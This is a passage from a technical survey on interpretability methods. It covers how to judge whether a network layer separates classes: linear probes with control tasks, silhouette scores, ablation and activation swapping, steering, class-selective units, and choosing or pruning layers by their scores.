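Trained classifiers can err in the opposite direction and find a separation that isn't there. A flat boundary in a layer with $D$ units can divide $D+1$ points in any way, unless the points all lie on one hyperplane. Aiersilan trained each probe on about 280 examples in layers with at least 3,584 units, so a probe could fit any labels perfectly. With so few examples for the number of units, high training accuracy doesn't show that a layer separates the classes. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 probes fitted their training data almost perfectly, and 426 of them failed on test data.

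Held-out inputs expose this kind of memorisation, but not if they closely resemble the training inputs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a test for this case. Their probes identified the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, a language model with bidirectional LSTM layers. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used it wherever the word occurred. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. The difference between the two accuracies is called selectivity:

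$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear one could have done almost as well by memorising words. Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes words easier to recognise.

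The random labels in a control task have to be assigned to something that recurs in the test data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task simply as random labels assigned to inputs. If every input had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on held-out data, and selectivity would just be accuracy on the real task minus chance.

A probe trained on sleep data can learn to recognise individual sleepers, just as one trained on text can learn to recognise individual words. To test for this, one can give each person a single random stage for the whole night and divide the epochs at random into training and test sets. If the probe predicts these labels well, it can recognise individual sleepers. Splitting the real data by person then prevents it from using that ability to predict sleep stages. *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025)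 uses both precautions for phrases such as "day to day". No noun appears in both the training and the test data, and separate classifiers are trained on random labels tied to words.

Ordinary shuffled labels are still useful for judging the best of many layers. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model's medical answers were correct, and scored them by the chance that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5. With shuffled labels, the average over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer reached 0.62 in one case. With real labels, the scores were 0.71 to 0.77, which is still above 0.62, but by a smaller margin than a comparison with the average suggests.

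*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for being unlike real language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that prompts the language model itself reached 74% on the control task. That would make it the least selective method tested, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations, which reflects both the final accuracy and how hard the labels are to learn.

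A linear probe with a person-wise split and a control task is a reasonable default for measuring class separation. Neither the split nor the control task can detect a property that correlates with the label in both training and test data. For example, in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes were 100% accurate because the classes differed in format.

### Choosing a measure

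The choice depends on what one wants to know about the layer.

| Question | Measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does each class form one compact group? | Silhouette for each class, or GDV | Misses classes in several groups and differences confined to a few units |
| Can flat boundaries separate the classes? | Linear probe on held-out people, with a control task | Too few examples, or recognition of individual items |
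| Do similar inputs share a label? | Nearest neighbours from other people | Noise units |
| Could one find the classes without labels? | Clustering compared with the labels | Depends on the algorithm and its settings |

Reporting a cluster score and a linear probe's accuracy for the same layers and held-out inputs narrows down the possible reasons when they disagree. If the probe does well but the silhouette score is low, either the classes are spread out or split into several groups, or only a small share of the units separates them. A nearest-neighbour classifier helps to tell these cases apart, because it should do well if each class consists of several tight groups and worse if noise from the other units dominates the distances.

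If a nearest-neighbour classifier does well but a linear probe doesn't, the boundary is probably curved, or one class lies between two parts of another. A high silhouette score with poor probe accuracy suggests an error, since a linear probe should easily separate compact classes that are far apart. Common causes are mismatched labels, too little training of the probe or too much regularisation.

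The two measures also support different claims about a change between layers. If probe accuracy is high and only the silhouette rises, the later layer has made the classes more compact but hardly more decodable, as in the last layers of TabPFN-3. If probe accuracy rises while the silhouette stays flat, the layer has made the classes easier to separate without clustering them more tightly. Neither result shows that the network uses the difference; testing that requires an intervention.

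## What a score shows about the features a model uses

A network's output may depend on a different property from the one a layer separates best. Suppose a network sorts pictures into squares and circles, and one of its layers has two units. The first outputs 5 for squares and -5 for circles. The second outputs 1 for red shapes and -1 for blue ones. Both outputs also contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the data, every square is red and every circle is blue, so either unit can tell the classes apart. But the network's output depends only on the colour unit. It is "square" when that unit's value is positive and "circle" when it is negative.

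The class centres are at (5, 1) and (-5, -1), so the variance between classes is $5^2+1^2=26$. The variance within classes is $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$, which gives a trace ratio of 52. We can then set the output of one unit at a time to 0 for every picture.

| Change to the layer | Trace ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 97.7% |
| Shape unit silenced | 4 | 97.7% |
| Colour unit silenced | 100 | 50% (chance) |

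The trace ratio is highest when the network's accuracy is at chance. A linear probe would be misleading in the same way, because the best linear classifier for this layer gives the shape unit five times the weight of the colour unit. If the next layer receives only the colour value, the trace ratio falls from 52 to 4 between the two layers. This would look like a serious loss on a depth profile, although the network has only dropped the shape value, which it never used.

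If the labels are meant to capture shape, colour is a shortcut feature, one that correlates with the label in the data but is not what the label describes. Testing on held-out pictures from the same source would not reveal the problem, because their squares are red too. The network would be right only 2.3% of the time on blue squares and red circles.

The strengths of the two signals in this example are arbitrary, but real networks also represent some features much more strongly than others for reasons unrelated to their use. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained models to report several features of their inputs. Features that were easy to compute, common in the data or learned early tended to dominate the activations, even though all the features played much the same role in the models' behaviour.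 A follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen et al., 2025), reports that training a model on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between hard and easy features, but that learning order did not fully explain the gap.

### Scoring one layer under several sets of labels

Recalculating the score on the same activations with different labels can show what a layer separates. This works only if the properties are balanced, meaning that every combination occurs equally often. In the original pictures, the shape and colour labels divide the data identically, so both give a trace ratio of 52.

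With equal numbers of red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, the shape and colour scores differ. Under the shape labels, the variance between classes is 25. The difference between red and blue now adds to the variance within classes, which is 0.25 + 1.25 = 1.5, so the trace ratio is 16.7. Under the colour labels, the ratio is 1/25.5, or 0.04. The layer therefore separates shape far better than colour, even though the network uses only colour. Balancing the labels lets us identify which property a score reflects, but not which property affects the output.

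The score of 0.04 also makes colour look almost absent, although a single threshold on the colour unit would classify 97.7% of the pictures correctly. Calculating the colour score separately for squares and circles, then averaging the two, removes the spread due to shape and raises the ratio to 1/0.5 = 2. The GDV gives a much smaller difference between the features, about -0.44 for shape and -0.34 for colour, because it standardises each unit first.

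Each set of labels needs its own baselines. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that colour could be decoded perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, and shape and texture well above chance. One property can therefore be easier to decode than another before any training. Training without labels can also separate classes whose members look alike, as in the deep belief network.

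#### Story and style in BERT

Banerjee, Schilling and Krauss (2025), in *Exploring Narrative Clustering in Large Language Models*, scored BERT's layers under two sets of labels, narrative and style. They took the opening lines of ten works, including *Twelfth Night* and *Angels and Demons*, and asked ChatGPT to rewrite each one in the style of the other nine authors. Ten rounds gave 1,000 texts, balanced across the ten narratives and ten styles. They recorded each layer's activations for the special token that BERT adds to the start of every text.

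The GDV was strongly negative with the narratives as labels, and more so in later layers. It stayed close to zero or slightly above when the styles were the labels instead. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that BERT prioritises content and encodes style only minimally.

The evidence supports the first half of this claim well, though "content" may largely mean shared names and vocabulary, which different versions of the same scene probably have in common. The second half goes further than the evidence. Differences between narratives count as spread within each style, just as shape did for colour, and they can hide a weaker grouping by style. Calculating the GDV for style within each narrative would be a fairer test. It is also unclear how well ChatGPT imitated the authors, so the styles may not have differed much.

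The design may explain even the slightly positive values. Each text shares its story with nine of the 99 other texts in its own style (9.1%) and with ten of the 100 texts in each other style (10%). Pairs from the same style are therefore slightly less likely to share a story, which makes them slightly further apart on average.

#### Sounds and letters in a speech network

Labels can also describe something the network never had to predict. *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* (Krug and Stober, 2020) studies a speech recogniser with 11 convolutional layers. The network learned to turn recordings into letters, but in its deeper layers the silhouettes were higher for phonemes (the individual sounds of speech) than for letters.

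Krug and Stober computed these silhouettes on groups found by a clustering algorithm, whereas the silhouettes discussed so far used known classes. They first averaged the activations over all occurrences of each phoneme, which gave one profile per phoneme, and did the same for each letter. The algorithm then grouped similar profiles. A high score means that the phoneme profiles form compact, well-separated groups. It doesn't mean that different recordings of the same phoneme lie close together, which a silhouette with known labels would measure.

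The phoneme silhouette score was highest in layer 9, but the clusters there were large and did not match phonetic categories. Recognisable categories appeared only from layer 10 on, where the score was lower. Krug and Stober suspect that the score fell because layers 10 and 11 have many more units than the others.

Their profiles partly account for what the model uses, because they weighted the activations by gradients, which measure how much a small change in a unit would change the predicted letter. The difference between phonemes and letters was smaller than in their earlier work without this weighting, and they think the weighting is the most likely reason. Some of the earlier advantage of phonemes may therefore have come from activations that hardly affected the output.

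### True and false answers

Several researchers have proposed detecting a language model's false answers from its hidden activations, assuming that these differ between true and false answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that this assumption holds for only one kind of false answer.

They gave Llama 3 and Mistral 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For each false answer, they blocked the attention layers from passing on information about the person named in the prompt and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the answer associated, since it rested on something the model had learned about that person. One example is placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago, a city that often appears near his name. They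 called the other false answers unassociated.

The table compares each kind of false answer with the correct ones. The last two rows give the chance that a detector ranks a random false answer above a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| | Unassociated: Llama | Unassociated: Mistral | Associated: Llama | Associated: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.397 | 0.327 | 0.002 | -0.001 |
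| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

About 84% of Llama's false answers were unassociated, so the classes "true" and "false" would have been fairly well separated. The separation follows whether the model is recalling something about the person, but someone who had only those two labels might have concluded that the layer represents truth. Popularity, which Cheang and colleagues measured by Wikipedia page views, is a shortcut feature here. Unassociated errors made up 94% of the answers about the least-known people and 34% of those about the best-known. Page views alone detect these errors almost as well as a probe does, but they are useless for detecting the associated ones.

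This result is partly circular, because the blocking test already selects associated errors for their resemblance to correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention layers. They also disturbed the activations of the person's name and of the last token, which played no part in the labelling, and again found that associated errors behaved like correct answers.

The probes still did somewhat better than guessing on the associated errors, so the activations hold some information about truth, though too little to rely on. Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to decline questions that had led to errors. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, compared with only 33% after training on associated errors.

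### Removing a unit or direction

The most direct test of whether a network uses a property is to remove it. For a single unit, this means fixing its output at 0 or at its average. A property can also lie along a direction that combines many units. If $v$ is that direction, with length 1, and $\bar h$ is the layer's mean activation, then

$$h'=h-\bigl((h-\bar h)\cdot v\bigr)\,v$$

gives every input the same value along $v$ and leaves everything else alone.

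The result of removing a direction depends on which direction is chosen, and a common choice is the line between the two class centres. In the original pictures of red squares and blue circles, this line runs from (-5, -1) to (5, 1), so it lies almost entirely along the shape unit. Removing it also removes the whole average difference in colour, so accuracy falls to chance. An analyst could easily but wrongly conclude that the network uses shape. Balanced data avoid this mistake because the line between the centres for shape then runs along the shape unit alone.

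When removing a feature changes nothing, the result is hard to interpret if the network has a spare copy of that feature. If the layer had two colour units with independent noise and the output used their average, accuracy would be 99.8%. It would drop only to 97.7% with one unit removed, and to 50% with both removed. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a probe on 9,216 units of BERT distinguished GPT-4's writing from human writing with 98.8% accuracy. Fixing the 53 to 92 most useful units at their averages lowered accuracy by 0.03 percentage points, about as little as fixing random units did. The paper attributes this to thousands of other units that carry the same information. The experiment tests what the probe relies on, not what BERT itself relies on.

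The replacement value can also affect the result. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that, in networks trained on CIFAR-10, fixing units at their average did more damage than fixing them at 0. After ReLU, later layers often receive 0 but may rarely receive the average. Any removal can produce activations that never occur in normal use, and this alone may change the output.

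Good controls make general damage to the model easier to recognise. One control is to remove the same number of random units, which shows how much any removal hurts. An even better one is to measure the effect on a second property of the same input. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) used puzzle boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit. Removing the units tied to one cell lowered the probability of its correct digit by 0.59 but barely affected the other cell, whereas general damage would have harmed both.

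### Swapping activations between inputs

We can also replace a unit's value with its value from another input, rather than erasing it. If we run the network on a red square but give the colour unit its value from a blue circle, the output becomes the one for the blue circle. Swapping the shape unit instead leaves the output unchanged. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because we can predict which answer the network should give, and random damage would rarely produce exactly that answer.

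Each swapped value is one that the network really produces, so swapping tends to disturb the later layers less than removal does. But the combination of values can still be new. For example, no picture in the original data gives 5 on the shape unit and -1 on the colour unit. In the BERT study of GPT-4's writing, a form of swapping showed that the selected units were partly necessary, which the removal test had mostly missed.

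Steering a model by adding a direction to its activations is a related test. The strength of the addition has to be comparable between layers or models. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, set it as a share of the length of the activation vector:

$$h'=h+c\,\lVert h\rVert\,v$$

After Wu and colleagues corrected the steering strength and chose the layer on separate data, they could no longer detect a trend for larger Qwen3 models to be easier to steer. Without the correction, the same nominal strength changed the activations by between 12% and 27% of their length, depending on the model's size. The researchers also required that the opposing concept's direction reverse the effect and that random directions have no effect.

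Their results show that picking units by how well they separate a concept can be misleading. Forcing the most selective single units to a fixed value made the text worse without moving it towards the concept, although directions across many units did steer it. The units' selectivity was also partly due to chance. In one typical model, the gap between a unit's responses to its concept and to other inputs was about six standard deviations on the data used to choose the unit, but only about two on new data.

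### Breaking the shortcut

We can also change the inputs instead of the network, so that the shortcut no longer matches the label. In the picture example, this means testing the network on blue squares and red circles. It classifies them by colour, so we can tell from its answers, without examining a hidden layer, that it uses the shortcut.

Deep sleep is most common early in the night, so a recurrent sleep network could partly rely on the time since the recording began. To test this, one can start the recording in the middle of the night and compare the predictions with those the network makes for the same epochs in the full recording, leaving out the first few minutes, when its memory is still filling. To test the suspicion about eye movements in Paisarnsrisomsuk and colleagues' network, one can replace the eye channel of an N2 epoch with that of a REM epoch and keep the EEG. If the prediction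 moves towards REM, the network uses the eye channel.

This test measures the model's output on inputs where the shortcut fails, which is usually what people care about. However, one has to think of the shortcut first. The test also doesn't show where in the network the shortcut takes effect. To find where, one can record activations for the altered inputs and swap them into the original run, one layer at a time.

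### Class-selective units

The question of separation and use has a longer history for single units. Many networks contain units that respond mainly to one class, and it is tempting to assume that these are the important ones. Morcos and colleagues tested this assumption with a selectivity index:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average output for the class it responds to most, and $\mu_{\text{other}}$ is its average over the remaining classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

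"On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization" compares each unit's class selectivity with the drop in accuracy when that unit is silenced. In a dense network trained on MNIST, the two were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was -0.428, so silencing a more selective unit tended to reduce accuracy less. Nearly all of this negative relation came from the early layers, and in the later layers the two were unrelated.

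Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, they silenced a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Silencing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50%. With 365 classes, a drop of 50 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. A unit's selectivity predicted quite well the largest drop that silencing it caused in any single class, although the largest of 365 noisy differences will always be partly due to chance.

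Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out a more basic limitation of silencing in *Selectivity considered harmful*. Silencing removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it, so it can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises selectivity.

A moderate penalty on selectivity lowered the average selectivity index of a residual network trained on Tiny ImageNet from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised its accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. On CIFAR-10, a penalty could reduce selectivity by a factor of 20 while lowering accuracy by about two points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting.

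A network could satisfy the penalty and still separate the classes by spreading the difference between them over many units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed about the same. In those layers, close to the output, some direction still separated the classes when no single unit did. A silhouette could detect this separation because rotating the activations doesn't change the score.

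Later work suggests that the answer depends on the layer and on the stage of training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked ResNet-50 throughout its training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first few passes through the data, then fell again everywhere except in the last group of blocks. In that last group, silencing the selective units did more damage than silencing random ones. In the earlier groups, silencing selective units did less damage than silencing random ones, though its effect was greatest at the start of training. Penalising selectivity impaired learning when the penalty applied from the beginning, but made little difference when it applied only from the fifth pass on. The finding for the last group seems to conflict with Morcos and colleagues' result for late layers. One possible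 reason is that Ranadive and colleagues silenced more and more units together, which also removes units that duplicate each other.

Results from other kinds of network are mixed. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, silenced 22 units of an audio model that respond to both angry and happy speech, which worsened its recognition of both emotions. When they silenced 26 units that respond to classical music and jazz, the clearest effect was better recognition of country and pop. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), units that respond to one meaning of a word affected a language model's output three to five times as much as comparable units, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in the largest models. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) found that removing units selective for the doer of an action, before further training, slightly hurt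 two small models and helped a larger one. These last results come from a single seed, and none of the models did well at the task to begin with.

### Comparing activation with relevance

Intervening on every unit and every combination of units is rarely practical. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) describes a method called CUTTIE that instead gives each unit two kinds of score, its activation and its relevance. To find the relevance, CUTTIE starts from one of the network's outputs and works backwards, dividing the output among the units that contributed to it. In the picture example, the shape unit has a large activation and a relevance of 0.

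CUTTIE then tests whether the scores carry information about the true target that the rest of the layer lacks. It groups similar units into a tree, then tests the whole layer, the branches, and finally single units, continuing down a branch only if the test above it succeeded. This keeps the chance of even one false finding in a layer at about 5%. Testing groups first also helps when two units are nearly identical, because each adds little when the other is present, but the pair may add a lot.

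The paper checks the method on a simulated layer of 32 units, each of which detects one short DNA pattern.

| Units | Pattern affects the target | Network uses the unit | Found with activations | Found with relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 8 (shortcuts) | No | Yes | No | No |
| 8 | No | No | No | No |

The last two columns distinguish how well features separate the classes from whether the model uses them. Ranking the units by relevance did not work because the shortcut units ranked as high as the useful ones. With 2,000 or more simulated sequences, CUTTIE found nearly all the units it should have.

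The relevance test gave less clear results when the shortcut patterns tended to occur together with patterns that affect the target. If the network used a shortcut unit but not the informative unit whose pattern tended to occur with it, the test picked out the shortcut, which stood in for the missing information. A positive result therefore does not prove that a unit's pattern influences the target.

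In a real network that predicts which stretches of zebrafish DNA are accessible in 12 cell types, the method selected 112 of 352 convolutional units by their relevance. The patterns these units detect generally matched known binding sites for proteins active in the corresponding cells. Relevance is calculated without changing the network, so a sensible next step would be to silence the selected units, or swap their values between sequences, to see how its predictions change.

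## Choosing, pruning and training layers by their scores

People use depth profiles to decide which layer to read from, where to cut a network short, and what to reward during training. A good score justifies these decisions only if the resulting system also does better on new inputs than one built with a simpler choice.

### Choosing a layer to read from

*HiProbe-VAD* detects unusual events in video with a linear classifier on one layer of InternVL2.5, a language model that also accepts images and video. The silhouette for normal against anomalous videos peaked around layer 20 on both UCF-Crime, which contains surveillance footage, and XD-Violence, which contains clips from films and YouTube. The table compares the layer the method selected with two fixed choices. The UCF-Crime figures are the chance, in percent, that the detector ranks a random anomalous frame above a random normal one.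 The XD-Violence figures are average precision, also out of 100.

| Layer | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 86.72 | 82.15 |
| Last | 83.21 | 79.28 |
| 16 | 78.60 | 75.61 |

The method selected the layer that did best, using the sum of three measures other than the silhouette, calculated on about 1% of the training videos. Two compare the distributions of each unit's values for normal and anomalous videos. The third, entropy, is high when a unit's values are evenly spread, whether or not the spread is related to the labels. On XD-Violence, all three peaked around layer 20, as the silhouette did, so selecting by silhouette would probably have led to a similar choice.

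Layer 16 did worse than the last layer, although it is only about four layers from the peak. "Use a middle layer" would have been poor advice for this model. The comparison covers only three layers, so another layer near the peak may do better than any of them.

The silhouette also indicated a good layer in the speech model Whisper. Yue and colleagues found that it peaked around layer 13, close to the peaks of classifier accuracy and mutual information, which measures how much information the activations contain about the labels.

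A separation score did less well in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), which detects false answers by language models. The most useful layers formed a continuous band, but ranking layers by Cohen's d (the difference between class means, measured in standard deviations) picked scattered layers. Only selection by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a classifier on part of the data and tests it on the rest, consistently matched or beat the best single layer.

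The silhouette needs labels too, so anyone who can calculate it can usually train a probe on the same inputs. If a linear classifier will use the layer's output, the probe's cross-validated accuracy is the more direct guide. The silhouette makes more sense when the output will be compared by distance, as in a nearest-neighbour search. In *HiProbe-VAD*, replacing the linear classifier with a distance-based one lowered performance on UCF-Crime by 6.4 points, so distances alone did not capture all the useful information in the layer.

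Whatever the criterion, the inputs used to choose a layer can't also provide a fair estimate of how well it works. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) therefore uses nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop chooses the layer and an outer loop tests it on programming tasks not used to choose it. Over 50 splits of 444 tasks, the inner loop chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in eight. Layer 30 and its neighbours were statistically indistinguishable, so the results don't establish layer 30 as the place where the model represents correctness.

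The natural baselines for a layer-selection method are the last layer, which requires no selection, and the best layer according to the labels. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) uses both to evaluate an index that needs no labels. The index most often selected layers near the end, where the average gain over the last layer was modest. Gains were larger when it selected very early or late-middle layers.

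### Cutting a network short

As a rule of thumb, Schilling and colleagues suggest ending a network at the last layer where the GDV improves rapidly. For their 15-layer dense networks, this gives 5 layers for MNIST, 7 for fashion-MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10. They report no accuracies for networks cut at these depths. Their CIFAR-10 networks of different depths do share a GDV curve, which offers some indirect support, because the last layer of a ten-layer network should then separate the classes about as well as the tenth layer of a deeper one. But they also suggest that adding layers to the 15-layer CIFAR-10 network could separate the classes further, which is hard to reconcile with stopping at ten.

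They apply similar reasoning to width, and would choose the design with fewer weights because networks of constant and shrinking width had almost the same profile. On MNIST, this choice reduces the weights up to the last hidden layer from about 1.12 million to 0.71 million. Comparing the accuracy of the two designs would be a more direct test.

Saffar and colleagues cut networks and measured their accuracy. They adapted Inception V3, an image network trained on ImageNet, to tell cats from dogs with only 2,000 training images. They calculated the separation index (the share of points whose nearest neighbour has the same label) at 17 places in the network, and cut it at the first place where the index came within 1% of its maximum. That was the 16th place, where the index was 0.88.

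They then selected channels from that layer one at a time, always adding the one that raised the index most. The index reached 0.916 with 34 channels, higher than with all 768. Finally, they replaced the original dense layers with two layers of 11 units each.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional weights | 21.80 million | 19.07 million |
| Dense weights | 18.88 million | 3,509 |
| All weights | 40.68 million | 19.07 million |
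| Test accuracy | 91.56% | 92.20% |

The network lost 21.6 million weights, more than half its total, but cutting the depth accounts for at most 2.7 million of them. The rest came from the dense layers, which could be tiny because they now received 306 numbers per image instead of 18,432. Accuracy rose by about six images in 1,000, so it is safer to conclude that it stayed the same.

For VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the results of the same procedure depend heavily on the tolerance. The first column gives this tolerance, which is the largest drop in the index that the researchers accepted when removing layers.

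| Tolerated loss | Weights removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 94.04% |
| 1% | 71.3% | 93.87% |
| 2% | 87.5% | 93.49% |
| 3% | 89.3% | 92.87% |
| 4% | 90.1% | 90.04% |
| 5% | 90.3% | 86.99% |

Raising the tolerance from 2% to 5% removes hardly any more weights but lowers accuracy by 6.5 points. A drop of a few percent in the index can therefore matter a great deal, even though it would be easy to overlook on a depth profile. The tolerance should come from a separate validation set, since choosing it by test accuracy would again be selection on the test set.

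Pruning sometimes raises accuracy. *CoSeP* (2025), which selects channels by how well they separate the classes, attributes this to less overfitting and less duplication among the remaining channels. But the method also trains the network briefly after pruning, so a fair comparison would give the original network the same extra training.

#### Does the score find the right place to cut?

If a network stays accurate after layers are removed at the point a score selects, that point was safe to cut, but other points may be just as safe. Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026) provide the evidence to check this in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*. After each pass through the training data, they calculate the inverse of the trace ratio in every layer and compare it with its value after the first pass. It tends to fall in late layers and rise in early ones, where the classes become less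 compact relative to the distances between them. Once no layer has changed direction for 15 passes, they remove the late layers, attach a new linear classifier and continue training.

Across 21 combinations of network and data set, the shortened networks had an average accuracy rank of 1.86 among the methods compared, against 2.86 for the full networks (lower is better), but the difference was not significant. The cuts removed 35% to 94% of the weights, so matching the full networks is a good result.

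Sciandra and colleagues also cut networks at a range of depths and trained the shortened versions from scratch. Many did well, and accuracy suffered mainly when the cut came too early. A rough guess at the depth would often have worked too, but they point out that one still needs some way to pick a depth without trying them all.

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, offer an explanation for why late layers are so often expendable. They found that in sufficiently deep image classifiers, the early layers make the classes linearly separable, and the later ones, which they call the tunnel, compress the activations with little effect on accuracy. They place the boundary at the first layer whose linear probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. In the tunnel, the silhouette score can keep rising while probe accuracy barely changes. Someone who cuts only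 where the silhouette score levels off may therefore keep many layers the task doesn't need.

### Training hidden layers to separate or mix the classes

Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2023), in *Hidden Classification Layers*, reward separation during training. They attach a linear classifier to each hidden layer and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}_{\text{output}}+\sum_j\lambda_j\,\mathrm{CE}_j$$

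CE is the cross-entropy, a loss that is high when a classifier gives the correct class a low probability. $\mathrm{CE}_j$ is the loss of the classifier on layer $j$, and $\lambda_j$ is its weight. Unlike training linear probes, training these classifiers also changes the layers below them.

Test accuracy rose in all 13 combinations of network and data set. On CIFAR-10 it went from 66.2% to 71.5% in LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and from 86.3% to 89.0% in a residual network. When the residual network also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the images, the gain shrank to 0.2 points (94.4% to 94.6%). The extra losses may therefore work mainly by reducing overfitting, which the altered copies also do. Apicella and colleagues do not report how much accuracy varied between random seeds. They also tried several combinations of the weights $\lambda_j$, which gave the new design more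 chances to do well than the original.

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, rewarded mixing in the hidden layers instead, and accuracy rose there too. Their measure for one point is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{-d(x_i,x_j)^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-d(x_i,x_k)^2/T}}$$

The fraction is the probability that a randomly drawn neighbour is from the same class, when nearer points are more likely to be drawn. The temperature $T$ controls how quickly the chance of being drawn falls with distance. In the earlier example, with class A at 0, 1 and 2 and class B at 5, 6 and 7, the probability for the point at 2 is 0.9997 when $T=1$ but only 0.53 when $T=25$. A low loss means the classes are separate, though each class may still form several groups.

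While training the output to classify correctly, Frosst and colleagues rewarded a high value of this loss in the hidden layers.

| Average test accuracy | Ordinary training | Mixing rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.82% | 99.16% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.25% | 91.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.71% | 89.90% |

The gains are small, and the networks used no other protection against overfitting, so mixing might add little to a well-tuned network. But each CIFAR-10 average covers 100 training runs, and an automatic search that could reward either separation or mixing also selected strong mixing. Ordinary training produced a similar pattern in the last block of a residual network, where the classes first separated and then mixed again in every layer but the final one, much like the early layers in Sciandra and colleagues' networks.

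The two training methods conflict less than they appear to. One rewards classes that a flat boundary can divide, and the other rewards points whose neighbours come from other classes than their own. The earlier example of two parallel lines satisfies both if the gap between the lines is smaller than the spacing between points along each line. A straight cut still separates the classes, but each point's nearest neighbour belongs to the other class. Training the same networks with each method, using the same altered images, would show whether the methods help for different reasons.

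### When more compact classes are worse

A class can become more compact because a layer has discarded differences that would be useful on new inputs. Suppose a class consists of two equally large subgroups. Members of the same subgroup are 1 apart, members of different subgroups are 4 apart, and the other class is 5 away. A typical point's average distance is $a=2.5$ to its own class and $b=5$ to the other, so its silhouette is 0.5. If the next layer merges the subgroups, so that all members of the class are 1 apart and the other class is still 5 away, the silhouette rises to 0.8 even though the layer no longer distinguishes the subgroups.

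Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer found that networks which keep such subgroups distinct tend to do better on new images. They trained more than 500 networks while varying eight settings, including the learning rate, depth and amount of dropout. They trained one set on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. Each broad class has five subclasses, such as orchids and roses among the flowers, but the networks never received these finer labels. The researchers calculated the silhouette of each subclass within its broad class.

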